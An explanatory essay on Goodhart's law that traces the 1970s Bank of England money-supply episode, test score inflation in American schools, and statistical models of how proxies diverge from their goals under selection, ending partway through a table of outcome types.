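# Goodhart's law and whether more complex control makes it better or worse

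## What is Goodhart's law, and what does it say about adding control?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people use the measure for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who put it into words in 1975 while advising the Bank of England. Goodhart was talking about the money supply, but others have since applied the idea to exam results, hospital statistics, citation counts and the scores engineers use to train AI systems.

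When a measure fails in this way, the people in charge usually add a second measure, a rule against the trick that someone has just found, a penalty, or an inspector. Whether such additions repair control or gradually make it worse doesn't follow from Goodhart's law, though people often argue as if it did. The British episode behind the law includes examples of both.

### British money in the 1970s

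Central banks cannot set inflation directly, so in the early 1970s many looked for something that moved with inflation and that they could hope to manage, and settled on the quantity of money. Britain had a narrow measure, M1, which was roughly the cash and bank balances that people could spend at once, and a broad measure, M3, which also included deposits that earned interest. Goodhart recalls in an account republished as *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the measure with the steadiest past relationship with national income.

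The Bank of England's economists used equations to estimate how much money people and firms would want to hold, based on real income, prices and interest rates. By 1972, one of them thought the results were accurate enough to guide policy. But the banking system had recently changed. Until 1971, the authorities had capped bank lending, and the big clearing banks had run a cartel that fixed the interest rates they charged and paid. Almost everyone involved thought the caps were distorting and only partly effective. In September 1971, under a reform called Competition and Credit Control, the Bank scrapped the caps and the banks gave up the cartel. The authorities then planned to control credit mainly through interest rates.

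Graham Hacche, a Bank economist, tested the equations in 1974 in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. He fitted them to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the miss was more than twice the equation's standard error (the typical size of its errors). For M1 only two misses were that large. Over the whole period M1 rose by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

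The cause was a change in the gap between the rate for borrowing and the rate for deposits. Under the cartel this gap had been constant, so the old data held no information about what would happen if it changed. After 1971 the banks bid against one another for large deposits, and the gap shrank and at times turned negative. A company that could borrow £1 million at 10% and deposit it at 11% would earn £10,000 a year, and M3 would rise by £1 million without anyone buying anything. Bankers called this the merry-go-round. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) still holds, as he did at the time, that much of the growth in M3 was artificial and mattered little to the real economy, though he grants that easy money did feed the boom of 1972 and 1973.

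This is an imperfect example of the law, because the reform would probably have broken the M3 equation even if no official had been watching M3. In February 1971, Goodhart had warned colleagues that M3 would mislead them after the change and that they should concentrate on M1, but only a muted version of the warning reached the Treasury. Comparisons between countries provide better evidence that targeting itself does damage. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, reports work by Andersen in 1985 on a range of developed economies, which found that the measure of money a country targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the measures it didn't target. Goodhart had noticed the same thing, with the worst breakdowns among the targeted measures. Some of that could be because officials had picked the measures with the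 best past records, which may have been partly due to luck.

The authorities required banks to leave sums called special deposits with the Bank of England, which was supposed to leave them short of funds for lending. The banks responded by bidding harder for deposits. That narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates still further and, Goodhart writes, gave the merry-go-round another twist. So at the end of 1973 the Bank added a control that Goodhart had devised, a penalty on banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. It was nicknamed the corset and was in force for most of the time until 1980. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) concludes that the corset largely contained the growth of large deposits but also tended to push banking business into other channels.

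Another possible repair was to improve the equation. Hacche tried adding the interest rate on large deposits, which improved the fit, but not enough to explain the earlier misses. Years later Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, included the rate on new high-interest chequing accounts and found no sign that the 1971 reform had destabilised the relationship. His equation also forecast well for twenty quarters beyond the data he had fitted it to. But Taylor knew by then which innovations had mattered, which an official in 1971 would have had to guess.

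In 1980 ministers built their strategy on £M3, the sterling version of M3, although its link with inflation had already gone. The simplest course would have been to switch to M1, whose link with national income had survived. According to *The 1981 Budget*, ministers were relying on the effect that public targets might have on confidence.

### Two wordings and two related laws

In a paper for a conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, is now easiest to find as a chapter reprinted in 1984. He later called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

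Most people know Goodhart's law in a different wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the spread of auditing in British universities. She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier, in a chapter on the history of accountability, that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and had attached Goodhart's name to the idea. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which does little to separate strong students from weak ones once everyone expects students to get it.

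Goodhart's sentence describes a tendency for a relationship between two quantities, such as M3 and national income, to collapse. Strathern's version refers to a single measure and allows no exceptions. It also omits the word "pressure", which suggested that light use of a measure might do less damage than heavy use. Neither sentence makes a claim about the goal. A relationship can collapse while the thing people care about gets better, gets worse or stays the same. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the law into four variants and describes the trouble as the stage at which further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which are very different outcomes for whoever is in charge.

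Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea by studying social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The last part is a claim about harm, which Goodhart did not make. Who came first is disputed. The usual citations for Campbell are from 1976 and 1979, but Jeff Rodamar has traced versions back to 1969, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) puts Campbell before Goodhart, with each working independently.

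In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people act on what they expect the authorities to do, so a relationship that held under one policy may not hold under another. Goodhart thinks his law captures the core of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, and is a little more general because the authorities change their behaviour too. In his view, once they have announced a target, they want to show success and may ignore manipulation of the figures.

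### Goal, proxy and discrepancy

A household example is enough to fix the terms. A parent wants a child to read well. That is the goal, G. The parent cannot see reading ability directly, so he pays £2 for every book the child finishes, and the count of finished books is the proxy, M. Put both on the same ten-point scale and the difference between them is the discrepancy, written ξ (the Greek letter xi):

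M = G + ξ

Suppose M and G both start at 5, so ξ is 0. A month after the payments begin, M has risen to 9. The child may have practised a lot but also chosen some thin books, so G is 6 and ξ is 3. She may have read a pile of books that taught her nothing, so G is still 5 and ξ is 4. Or she may have given up hard books and now read only picture books, so G has dropped to 4 and ξ is 5. The parent sees a 9 in each case. All three are Goodhart effects, because the proxy has become a worse guide to the goal, but the child has become a worse reader only in the third.

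A discrepancy between M and G becomes harmful when effort aimed at M goes into changing ξ. If ξ had stayed at 3 throughout, every change in M would have reflected a change in G.

Optimisation pressure is how hard the child searches for ways to raise the count, and paying £20 a book would produce more of it than paying £2. Control complexity is the number of measures, rules and checks, such as a minimum length, a list of approved titles, a quiz at the end, or a second parent who marks the quiz. The parent can change either one without changing the other, for example by raising the payment but adding no rules. Control complexity can also refer to the capacity of the model that does the measuring. Taylor's equation, with its extra interest rate, was more complex in that sense.

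The French government in colonial Hanoi used a simple scheme with a strong incentive. It paid a reward for each rat's tail, with no second measure as a check. People responded by releasing tailless rats, presumably to breed, and some set up rat farms (University of Bonn, 2023). The case is good evidence that a crude proxy can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether a more complex scheme would have gone better or worse.

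### Three claims about added control

People who distrust added control tend to conflate three claims. Let G(n) be the level the goal reaches with n controls, and C(n) the total cost of those controls.

- Each added control helps less than the last: G(n+1) − G(n) is still positive, but smaller than G(n) − G(n−1). These are diminishing returns.
- The total cost keeps rising: C(n+1) is greater than C(n).
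- At some point added control makes matters worse: G(n+1) is less than G(n). This is reversal.

Suppose the child's reading ability has slipped to 4, and successive rules raise it to 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75. Each rule helps less than the one before, but her reading never gets worse, however long the pattern continues. Now suppose each rule takes her parent an hour a month, and a point of reading ability is worth two hours a month to him. The first rule gains him the equivalent of four hours for one. The third breaks even, and the fourth is a loss, although the child is still improving. Someone who complains at that stage that more control makes things worse is right that the latest rule isn't worth the parent's time, but wrong if they mean that the child's reading has got worse.

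None of the three claims follows from Goodhart's law, which describes what happens to a proxy under pressure and does not address the number of controls.

Adding controls brings diminishing returns only under an extra assumption, such as that the parent closes the biggest loophole first and it stays closed. Without such an assumption, a second control can easily help more than the first. For example, a quiz achieves little while the child is allowed to choose picture books, but it achieves a good deal once the parent adds a list of approved titles.

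The claim about the burden of control follows almost from arithmetic if every control adds some burden and nobody ever removes one. But people do sometimes remove controls, as Britain did with its lending caps in 1971. Joseph Tainter, an archaeologist, has argued that whole societies put more and more resources into complexity and get less and less from it. His case depends on historical evidence, and Goodhart's law could be true even if he is wrong.

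Reversal requires the new control to damage the goal. For example, the quizzes might take up evenings that the child used to spend reading. The special deposits of 1972 and 1973 come close to an example, because they added to the money growth they were meant to restrain, which Goodhart can explain by the gap in interest rates. But M3 was itself a proxy. If much of its growth had little effect on the real economy, a control that increased M3 did not necessarily make inflation or output much worse.

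The law also doesn't support the opposite view, that enough added control will keep a proxy in line with its goal. A new rule may make gaming harder, and that can matter. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* points out that changing one's behaviour has a cost, so people may barely respond to a small change in policy. It adds that a run of small changes can build up into a large incentive, and that innovation makes responding cheaper over time. Which effect is stronger varies from case to case, and the proxy is poor evidence of which one it is. Under the corset, the Bank could see growth in large deposits slow while some of the business moved elsewhere. Showing that a control has helped or harmed requires evidence about G that does not come from M, and the parent was paying for books in the first place because he had no easy way to get such evidence.

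## In what ways does a proxy come apart from its goal?

Whether an added control helps depends on how the proxy fails. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described four mechanisms of failure in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which David Manheim helped him turn into their 2018 paper. They called the mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. AI researchers still use these names, for instance in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026).

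In the paper, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can see only a proxy, M, and accepts anything that scores above some threshold on M. Raising the threshold adds optimisation pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant work with one measure at a time. They write in a footnote that multiple metrics follow "similar dynamics", but they don't show it, so readers have to work out the effect of extra measures for each mechanism. School tests are a good example to use, with G as what a pupil has learned and M as the pupil's mark.

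### Luck in the marks

In regressional Goodhart, which affects every inexact measure, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. A pupil with a very high mark has probably learned a lot, but has probably also been lucky with the questions. Picking pupils by their marks therefore means picking partly for luck, and the chosen pupils will on average have learned less than their marks suggest.

Suppose learning has a standard deviation of 10 points across pupils, so a typical pupil is about 10 points from the average. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 100. If one test adds noise with a variance of 25, learning accounts for 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80 of the variance in marks. If learning and noise both follow the normal curve, the same fraction of a pupil's lead is real on average, so a pupil who scores 25 points above the average is likely to be about 20 points above it in learning.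 That fraction may not hold if the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme luck is much more common.

Averaging several tests reduces only the error that is independent from test to test. If all the error is independent, averaging k tests divides its variance by k, and the fraction of the lead that is real becomes 100/(100 + 25/k). But some of the error may be common to every test, because some pupils are good at exams or because the papers all use the same style of question. If 10 of the 25 units of error variance are common to every test, the fraction is 100/(110 + 15/k).

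| Tests averaged | Real part of the lead, all noise independent | Real part of the lead, 10 of the 25 shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Testing costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, but the benefit of each extra test shrinks. With independent noise, the second test adds 0.09, while the fourth through tenth together add about 0.05. If a college admits the top tenth of pupils, its students would average 15.7 points above the mean in learning with one test, 16.5 with two and 17.3 with ten. At some point another test isn't worth the money, but adding tests doesn't make the results worse unless it takes time away from lessons.

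Real schools show a similar benefit from averaging. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) used North Carolina test data to predict how schools would do a year or two later. A carefully weighted average of past years explained more than twice as much of the variation as a single year did. In most cases, a simple average achieved more than half of that improvement.

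Testing more pupils on the same day is less useful. In a companion paper, Kane and Staiger (2002) separate the luck of which children are in a year group from one-off events, such as a flu season or a dog barking in the playground during the test. A bigger year group reduces the first kind of error but not the second, because these events affect the whole group.

Other refinements reduce bias but add noise. Children with more educated parents tend to get higher marks, so ranking schools by average mark partly ranks them by their intake. Some states instead measured how much each pupil had gained since the previous year. This removes part of the bias, though in North Carolina the children of more educated parents also gained more. Gains are also a noisier measure, because schools differ less in gains than in average marks. Among the smallest fifth of schools, Kane and Staiger estimate that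 temporary factors accounted for 27% of the variance in average marks and 56% of the variance in gains.

California made its school awards noisier by adding measures. To win, a school had to improve overall and also in each sizeable ethnic or low-income group. Scores for small groups jump around from year to year, so each extra group gave a school another chance to miss the award through bad luck. If each group had an independent 70% chance of passing, a school with one group would win 70% of the time and a school with four would win 24% of the time. The real gap was smaller, but among the smallest schools the racially mixed ones were still only about half as likely to win as the others, although their scores had grown slightly more (36.0 points against 33.4). The state had a good reason for the rule, which was to stop schools neglecting minority pupils, but it made the award a worse guide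 to which schools had improved most.

So the footnote about "similar dynamics" is only loosely true. Several noisy measures are still noisy, but averaging them reduces the effect of luck, while requiring a school to pass all of them can increase it.

### The optimiser's curse

A school district compares three teaching methods and adopts the one with the best trial results. Even if the trials are fair, the chosen method will usually do worse than its trial predicted, because a method is more likely to rank first if chance error inflated its results. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

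In their illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* gives 0.85 as the expected disappointment. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about 2 for 30 options.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the gaps between the options' true values grow. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options. With a gap of 1, the disappointment is 0.54 and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. Their original figures understated the problem, giving a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1.

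*Goodhart Taxonomy* counts the optimiser's curse as an example of the regressional variant. The arithmetic is the same as for the lucky pupil, but here the problem is the forecast. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the optimiser expects too much from decisions that aren't themselves bad.

*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that the harder people try to get what they want, the more they do things that stop them getting it. A commenter replied that the curse leaves optimisers disappointed but still better off than people who didn't optimise. The commenter is right as long as all the estimates are about equally noisy, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet.

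Noise in a proxy can be enough to make choosing the highest estimate worse than choosing at random, if some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth 10 each, whose estimates are accurate to within about 2, and five worth −20 each, whose estimates are typically off by 100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so choosing by estimate gives an average value of about −17, compared with −5 for choosing at random.

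A milder version of this happened in North Carolina, which each year honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most. Small and large schools had similar average gains in maths, but the gains varied over four times as much among the smallest tenth of schools as among the largest tenth. Kane and Staiger found that between 1997 and 2000 the smallest schools were 23 times more likely than the largest to make the list. Small schools were also at the bottom more often, and nearly all the primary schools the state sent assistance teams to were among the smallest 40%.

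Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards its prior expected value, and to pull noisier estimates further. If true quality has a variance of 100, a school that scores 20 points above average with a noise variance of 25 keeps 0.80 of its lead, which puts its adjusted score 16 points above average. A school that scores 30 points above average with a noise variance of 100 keeps only 0.50 of its lead, or 15 points, and so falls behind the first. The adjusted score is a more complex proxy than the raw score and a better one. But it relies on knowing how noisy each score is and how much schools really differ, and Arbital warns that a wide enough search will also find any large mistake in those figures.

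*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't deserve the name, because the measure was imperfect before anyone used it and is no worse afterwards. In the example of a single test, the correlation between marks and learning is 0.89 among all pupils and about 0.64 among the top tenth, so it is weaker in the group that anyone would select. But the test has not changed, and the same factor of 0.80 applies throughout. This seems to me a fair reason to treat this variant as the mildest of the four, as Garrabrant does, and not to count it as evidence that targets ruin measures.

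### Marks outside the usual range

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches scores where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes, and added complexity helps with only one.

One is a model that is too simple, which they call model insufficiency. Suppose that a pupil who scores s points above average on a test of basic skills has really learned s − s²/100 points more than average. Learning rises more slowly than the score because very high scores on easy questions increasingly reflect speed and neatness. If an official has seen only scores up to 10 points above average, a straight-line estimate of 0.9 points of learning per point scored is never wrong by more than a quarter of a point in that range. At 40 points above average, the estimate is 36 points of learning, but the true figure is 24. Adding a squared term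 to the formula removes the error entirely.

The squared term is hard to find because it creates a bend of only a quarter of a point, while luck moves each mark by 5. The official would need a lot of data or some scores from further out. Extra terms can also fit the noise, which is known as overfitting.

The other cause is a change of regime, where different rules apply beyond some point. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In a school system, class averages up to 95% might reflect learning fairly well, while most averages above 95% come from classes that saw the exam in advance. If seeing the exam raises a class's average by 40 points on average, a class that scored 97% this way would be expected to score about 57% without it.

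A formula fitted to marks below 95% would not reveal this, however detailed it was. The Bank of England's economists had a similar problem in 1971, because their data came from years in which the gap between lending and deposit rates had never moved. Someone has to either examine the classes above 95% or stop selecting before that point. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests stopping earlier, by choosing an option with a high score but not one so high that it falls outside the range already observed.

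Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which nobody cheats and the proxy contains no noise. Suppose marks (M) and learning (G), both measured from the average, are correlated among ordinary pupils, but limited time keeps every pupil within the circle M² + G² = R². If we look for the highest mark among a few hundred pupils, we will find someone who is good at both. As the number of pupils grows without limit, the search will end at the edge of the circle, where M = R and G = 0, with a pupil who has put everything into marks and learned no more than average.

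A second measure could help a great deal here. If it tracked learning exactly and counted equally with the mark, the search would end where M and G were both about 0.7R. This improvement depends on the second measure still tracking learning at the edge, where people are least likely to have tested it.

### Acting on the mark

So far the regulator has only chosen among existing pupils or schools. Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator changes something to raise the proxy. It can't occur when a head teacher uses test results to pick the better of two textbooks, because she doesn't alter either book. It can occur once she tries to raise the results by changing something, and she might intervene in three places.

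She might act on something that causes both marks and learning, such as attendance. If every pupil starts coming to school every day, marks and learning both rise. But attendance no longer differs between pupils, so it no longer contributes to the correlation between marks and learning. Marks therefore become a poorer guide to which pupils have learned most.

A teacher might act on an intermediary, a step between the goal and the proxy. Knowing some history helps a pupil write a good essay, and the essay earns the mark. If the whole class memorises one model essay, the marks go up but no longer depend on what the pupils know. She might also change the marks themselves, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Neither method has to reduce learning directly, although memorising the essay may take time away from it.

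Extra questions help if they test learning in a form that pupils haven't been specifically taught to answer. Kane and Staiger cite figures from New Jersey in the 1970s, where 86% of pupils passed when adding decimals set out vertically, but only 46% when the decimals were set out horizontally. For subtraction, the figures were 78% and 30%. The state would have learned much more from a test with both layouts than from one with only vertical sums. Doubling the number of vertical sums would mostly have measured the same narrow skill more precisely.

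Wider test coverage can also change what schools teach. In the early 1990s, Kentucky tested science in the fourth grade and maths in the fifth, and teachers shifted lesson time to the subject tested in their grade. Testing both subjects in both grades would have removed the reason to do this. Manheim's general argument for this kind of complexity is that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing, so even a rough measure of them relieves some of the pressure to drop them. He also points out that more tests take up more class time and don't help if pupils can cheat on all of them.

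### People who want the mark

In adversarial Goodhart, someone else has an interest in the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant by whether that person already had a reason to interfere or the regulator gave them one.

The former case is close to Campbell's law. Suppose an education authority will adopt whichever reading scheme gets the best marks. Its measure is M = G + X, where X is the head start that pupils in the trial schools had. A publisher who knows this can trial its most profitable scheme in the schools with the strongest pupils. In the paper's notation, the publisher selects for a high value of its own goal multiplied by X. When the authority then selects for high marks, it selects for a high X, and so for the publisher's profits, even though nobody has falsified any marks.

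A third test in the same schools wouldn't help, because it would have the same X. Assigning schools to schemes at random would help, because the publisher could no longer choose X. Random assignment makes the trial more complicated to run, but the benefit comes from removing that choice, not from adding measures.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator, by rewarding results, gives the agent a motive to raise M. The agent adds M to his existing goals and looks for a cause of M that the regulator had ignored. For a school, one such cause is which pupils take the test. Schools could often excuse pupils with learning disabilities or limited English, and absent pupils didn't count, so a school could raise its average by keeping weak pupils out. Several states added rules against this. Massachusetts and Colorado counted absent pupils as failing, while Florida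 and Michigan barred schools from the top ratings if too many pupils had missed the test.

An agent can also exploit a rule without altering any marks. Kane and Staiger point out that a large school in North Carolina could improve its chances of an award by splitting into smaller units, whose scores would be noisier. Under California's rule, a district with four small, evenly mixed schools could nearly double each school's chance of an award by segregating them by race. They don't report that any district did so. But the state had created this incentive to harm pupils by adding a measure meant to protect them, and a simpler rule would not have created it.

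The cobra effect takes its name from a poorly supported story about colonial Delhi, in which the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. When the payments stopped, the story goes, the breeders released the snakes, leaving more cobras than before. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story through newspapers and government records and finds a real bounty in Madras, where the authorities paid for more than 1.25 million snakes in the year to March 1873. They then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras, apparently because of the cost.

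A newspaper that year mentioned an allegation of breeding, but added that the number of wild snakes people could catch seemed unlimited. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no cases. When it asked the Bombay Natural History Society ten years later, the society's secretary thought breeding in captivity "highly improbable" and suggested that villagers were collecting wild eggs and keeping them until they hatched. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001.

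The Friends of Snakes Society found no prosecutions, but it is a snake-rescue group with a clear opinion on the matter, and a lack of prosecutions doesn't prove that nobody bred cobras. However, *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019) and *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) also report little evidence for the Delhi story. The rats of Hanoi are a better historical example.

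### Does a better test stop the gaming?

American school tests provide stronger evidence than the snakes do, because their scores can be compared with those on a second test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the country, and schools gain little by preparing for it. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade maths scores in Kentucky rose four times as much on the state test as on NAEP. Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. When researchers asked Kentucky teachers to explain the gains, more than half pointed to practice materials and to familiarity with the test, and only 16% pointed to broad improvements in knowledge and skills.

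Improving a test does not seem to be enough to prevent score inflation. Kentucky's test was not crude, but Daniel Koretz, who studied it, argues in Education Week that even a test that matches the curriculum well can only sample it, as a poll samples voters, and that high stakes push teachers to focus on the part that is sampled. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

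These comparisons call for caution. Kentucky's test emphasized general problem-solving more than NAEP did, so some of the gap may reflect real learning that NAEP missed. In North Carolina, the gains on the two tests were similar. Richard Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for high stakes inflating scores is thin and that researchers have overlooked deliberate cheating by teachers. If he is right, the remedy would be better test security more than better questions, but scores would still have risen without students learning more.

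An adversary can respond to each new measure, and Manheim notes that the regulator has to find the weaknesses of every measure it adds. But a regulator can sometimes make gaming harder without adding measures. Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the test covers 10. If teachers know which 10, they can teach those and ignore the rest. If the examiners draw 10 at random each year and keep them secret, the test is no longer than before, but a class that has covered 60 topics can expect to know about 6 of the 10, so the best way to raise the mark is to teach more of the syllabus. Manheim recommends secrecy and randomisation partly for this reason, though he warns that people gradually work out what a secret measure contains and may think it unfair.

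Garrabrant also suggests the opposite approach, using a proxy so simple, and optimising it so hard, that an adversary has no room to influence the result. He says this is not a good plan, but it is the best he has against a very capable opponent.

A second measure can also serve as a check on the first if it is left out of the rewards. For regressional errors, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using one proxy to make a choice and another, with independent errors, to estimate how good that choice was. NAEP served as a similar check on errors that teachers had caused. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, RAND researchers compared Texas's state test with NAEP and found serious reasons to doubt the state's reported gains.

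The check had a weakness, because NAEP left out pupils who needed special arrangements such as extra time. Between 1992 and 2000 the share of pupils excluded rose by 3.5 percentage points in the average state and by 10 in North Carolina. North Carolina's eighth-grade maths scores had risen by 0.42 standard deviations more than the national average. Kane and Staiger calculate that, even on an extreme assumption, exclusions could have added at most 0.25 standard deviations to the state's scores, which leaves some of the extra gain unexplained by exclusions.

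## When does more optimisation harm the goal?

A college that admits the top tenth of pupils by test mark gets better students than one that admits the top half, even though luck played a bigger part in the top tenth's marks. If it admitted only the top thousandth, its students might be better than the top tenth, about the same, or worse.

Researchers study this using the same rising threshold as Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator. Every option, whether a pupil or a draft answer from an AI system, has M = G + ξ. Picking the highest-scoring of N options is much the same, because the top scorer out of 1,000 usually comes from about the top thousandth. Nobody in this model cheats or reacts to the threshold, so any harm comes from selection alone.

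### Normal errors

Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and M and G have a correlation of 0.8. The winner's expected goal value is then 0.8 times its expected proxy score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average.

| Options searched (N) | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected goal | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | |
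| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 0.49 |

Each row takes ten times as much search as the one above it but adds a smaller gain. This is because the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is on average no more than √(2 ln N), a well-known result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of AI answers. That limit is only twice as high for 10,000 draws as for 10.

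The returns diminish but do not reverse. The discrepancy grows along with the goal and makes up 36% of the winner's lead on the proxy, however many options there are.

The same arithmetic shows how searching more options compares with measuring each one better. Averaging three independent proxies of this quality raises the correlation with the goal from 0.80 to 0.92. With 100 options, measuring each one three times does about as well as measuring 300 options once. With 10,000 options, measuring each one three times takes 30,000 measurements, while matching the result by measuring each option once would take nearly 120,000. In the normal case, then, extra measures become more valuable as optimisation pressure rises.

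As with the single school test, the correlation between M and G weakens among the selected options even while selection is still working. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation shrinks very slowly towards zero as the threshold rises.

### Larger errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main finding is that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies are. A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare three proxies that all have the same correlation with it, 0.99. They differ only in the shape of the discrepancy:

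- With a normal discrepancy, large errors become rare faster and faster.
- With an exponential discrepancy, each extra step of a given size makes an error rarer by the same factor.
- With a power-law discrepancy, each doubling in size makes an error rarer by the same factor, which is eight in this example. This is a heavy tail.

| Share of options kept | Expected goal, normal | Expected goal, exponential | Expected goal, power law |
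|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 15% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Top 4% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The three proxies are nearly indistinguishable until selection narrows to the top 4%. Beyond that point, results keep improving with normal errors, stop improving with exponential errors, and get worse with power-law errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general when the goal has an upper limit and the proxy's error is independent of the goal. As selection tightens, the goal approaches its maximum with normal errors, reaches a plateau with exponential-tailed errors, and returns to the average of the unselected options with heavy-tailed errors.

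The plateau occurs because ξ follows an exponential distribution. Once the threshold is above 1, no option can reach it without a contribution from ξ. Raising the threshold further then cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad options among those that pass stays the same.

When errors follow a power law, raising the threshold removes good options faster than bad ones. At a threshold of 3, an option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2, while an option with a goal value of 0 needs a rarer error of at least 3. The better option's advantage shrinks as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 100, they need errors of at least 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely, so a high score is almost no evidence of a high goal value.

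Among the selected options, those with a lower goal value can have higher scores on average. In this example, power-law errors above a given size average one and a half times that size. At a threshold of 3, options with a goal value of 0 need an error above 3 to be selected, so those selected have an average error of 4.5 and an average score of 4.5. Options with a goal value of 1 need an error above 2, so those selected have an average error of 3 and an average score of 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and goal among the selected options can fall to about −0.5.

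The goal's tail also matters. If G also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than ξ, the highest scores come mostly from exceptionally good options, and the proxy becomes more reliable as the threshold rises. If ξ has the heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually does harm, but the threshold can be very high before that happens. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, harm began only when selection reached about one option in four million.

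They also offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed discrepancies, which is that the share of options kept should be at least the ratio of the discrepancy's standard deviation to the goal's. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and a correlation of 0.99995 is needed to select only the top 1% safely.

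This rule does not apply to the normal case. With normal errors and a correlation of only 0.8, picking the best of 10,000 options was still better than picking the best of 1,000. Even for heavy tails, the rule is rough. In the power-law column above, following it would mean stopping at the top 15%, but the goal is highest at about the top 4% and stays above its value at the top 15% until about the top 0.6%. In the calculation where both tails were power laws, following the rule would have meant stopping at one option in 256, far short of one in four million.

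Adding measures helps less against heavy-tailed errors than against normally distributed ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average of several proxies has a tail as heavy as the worst of them. Averaging reduces the typical error, which delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. They suggest borrowing methods from robust statistics that limit the influence of extreme measurements, such as taking the median. If each of three proxies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a wild error, the average goes wrong about three times in a thousand. The median goes wrong only when at least two proxies fail together, about three times in a million. Both methods use three measures, so the improvement comes from how they are combined. The median doesn't help much if all three proxies share a flaw.

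### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible results of ever stronger optimisation into four types.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold keeps rising |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
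| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
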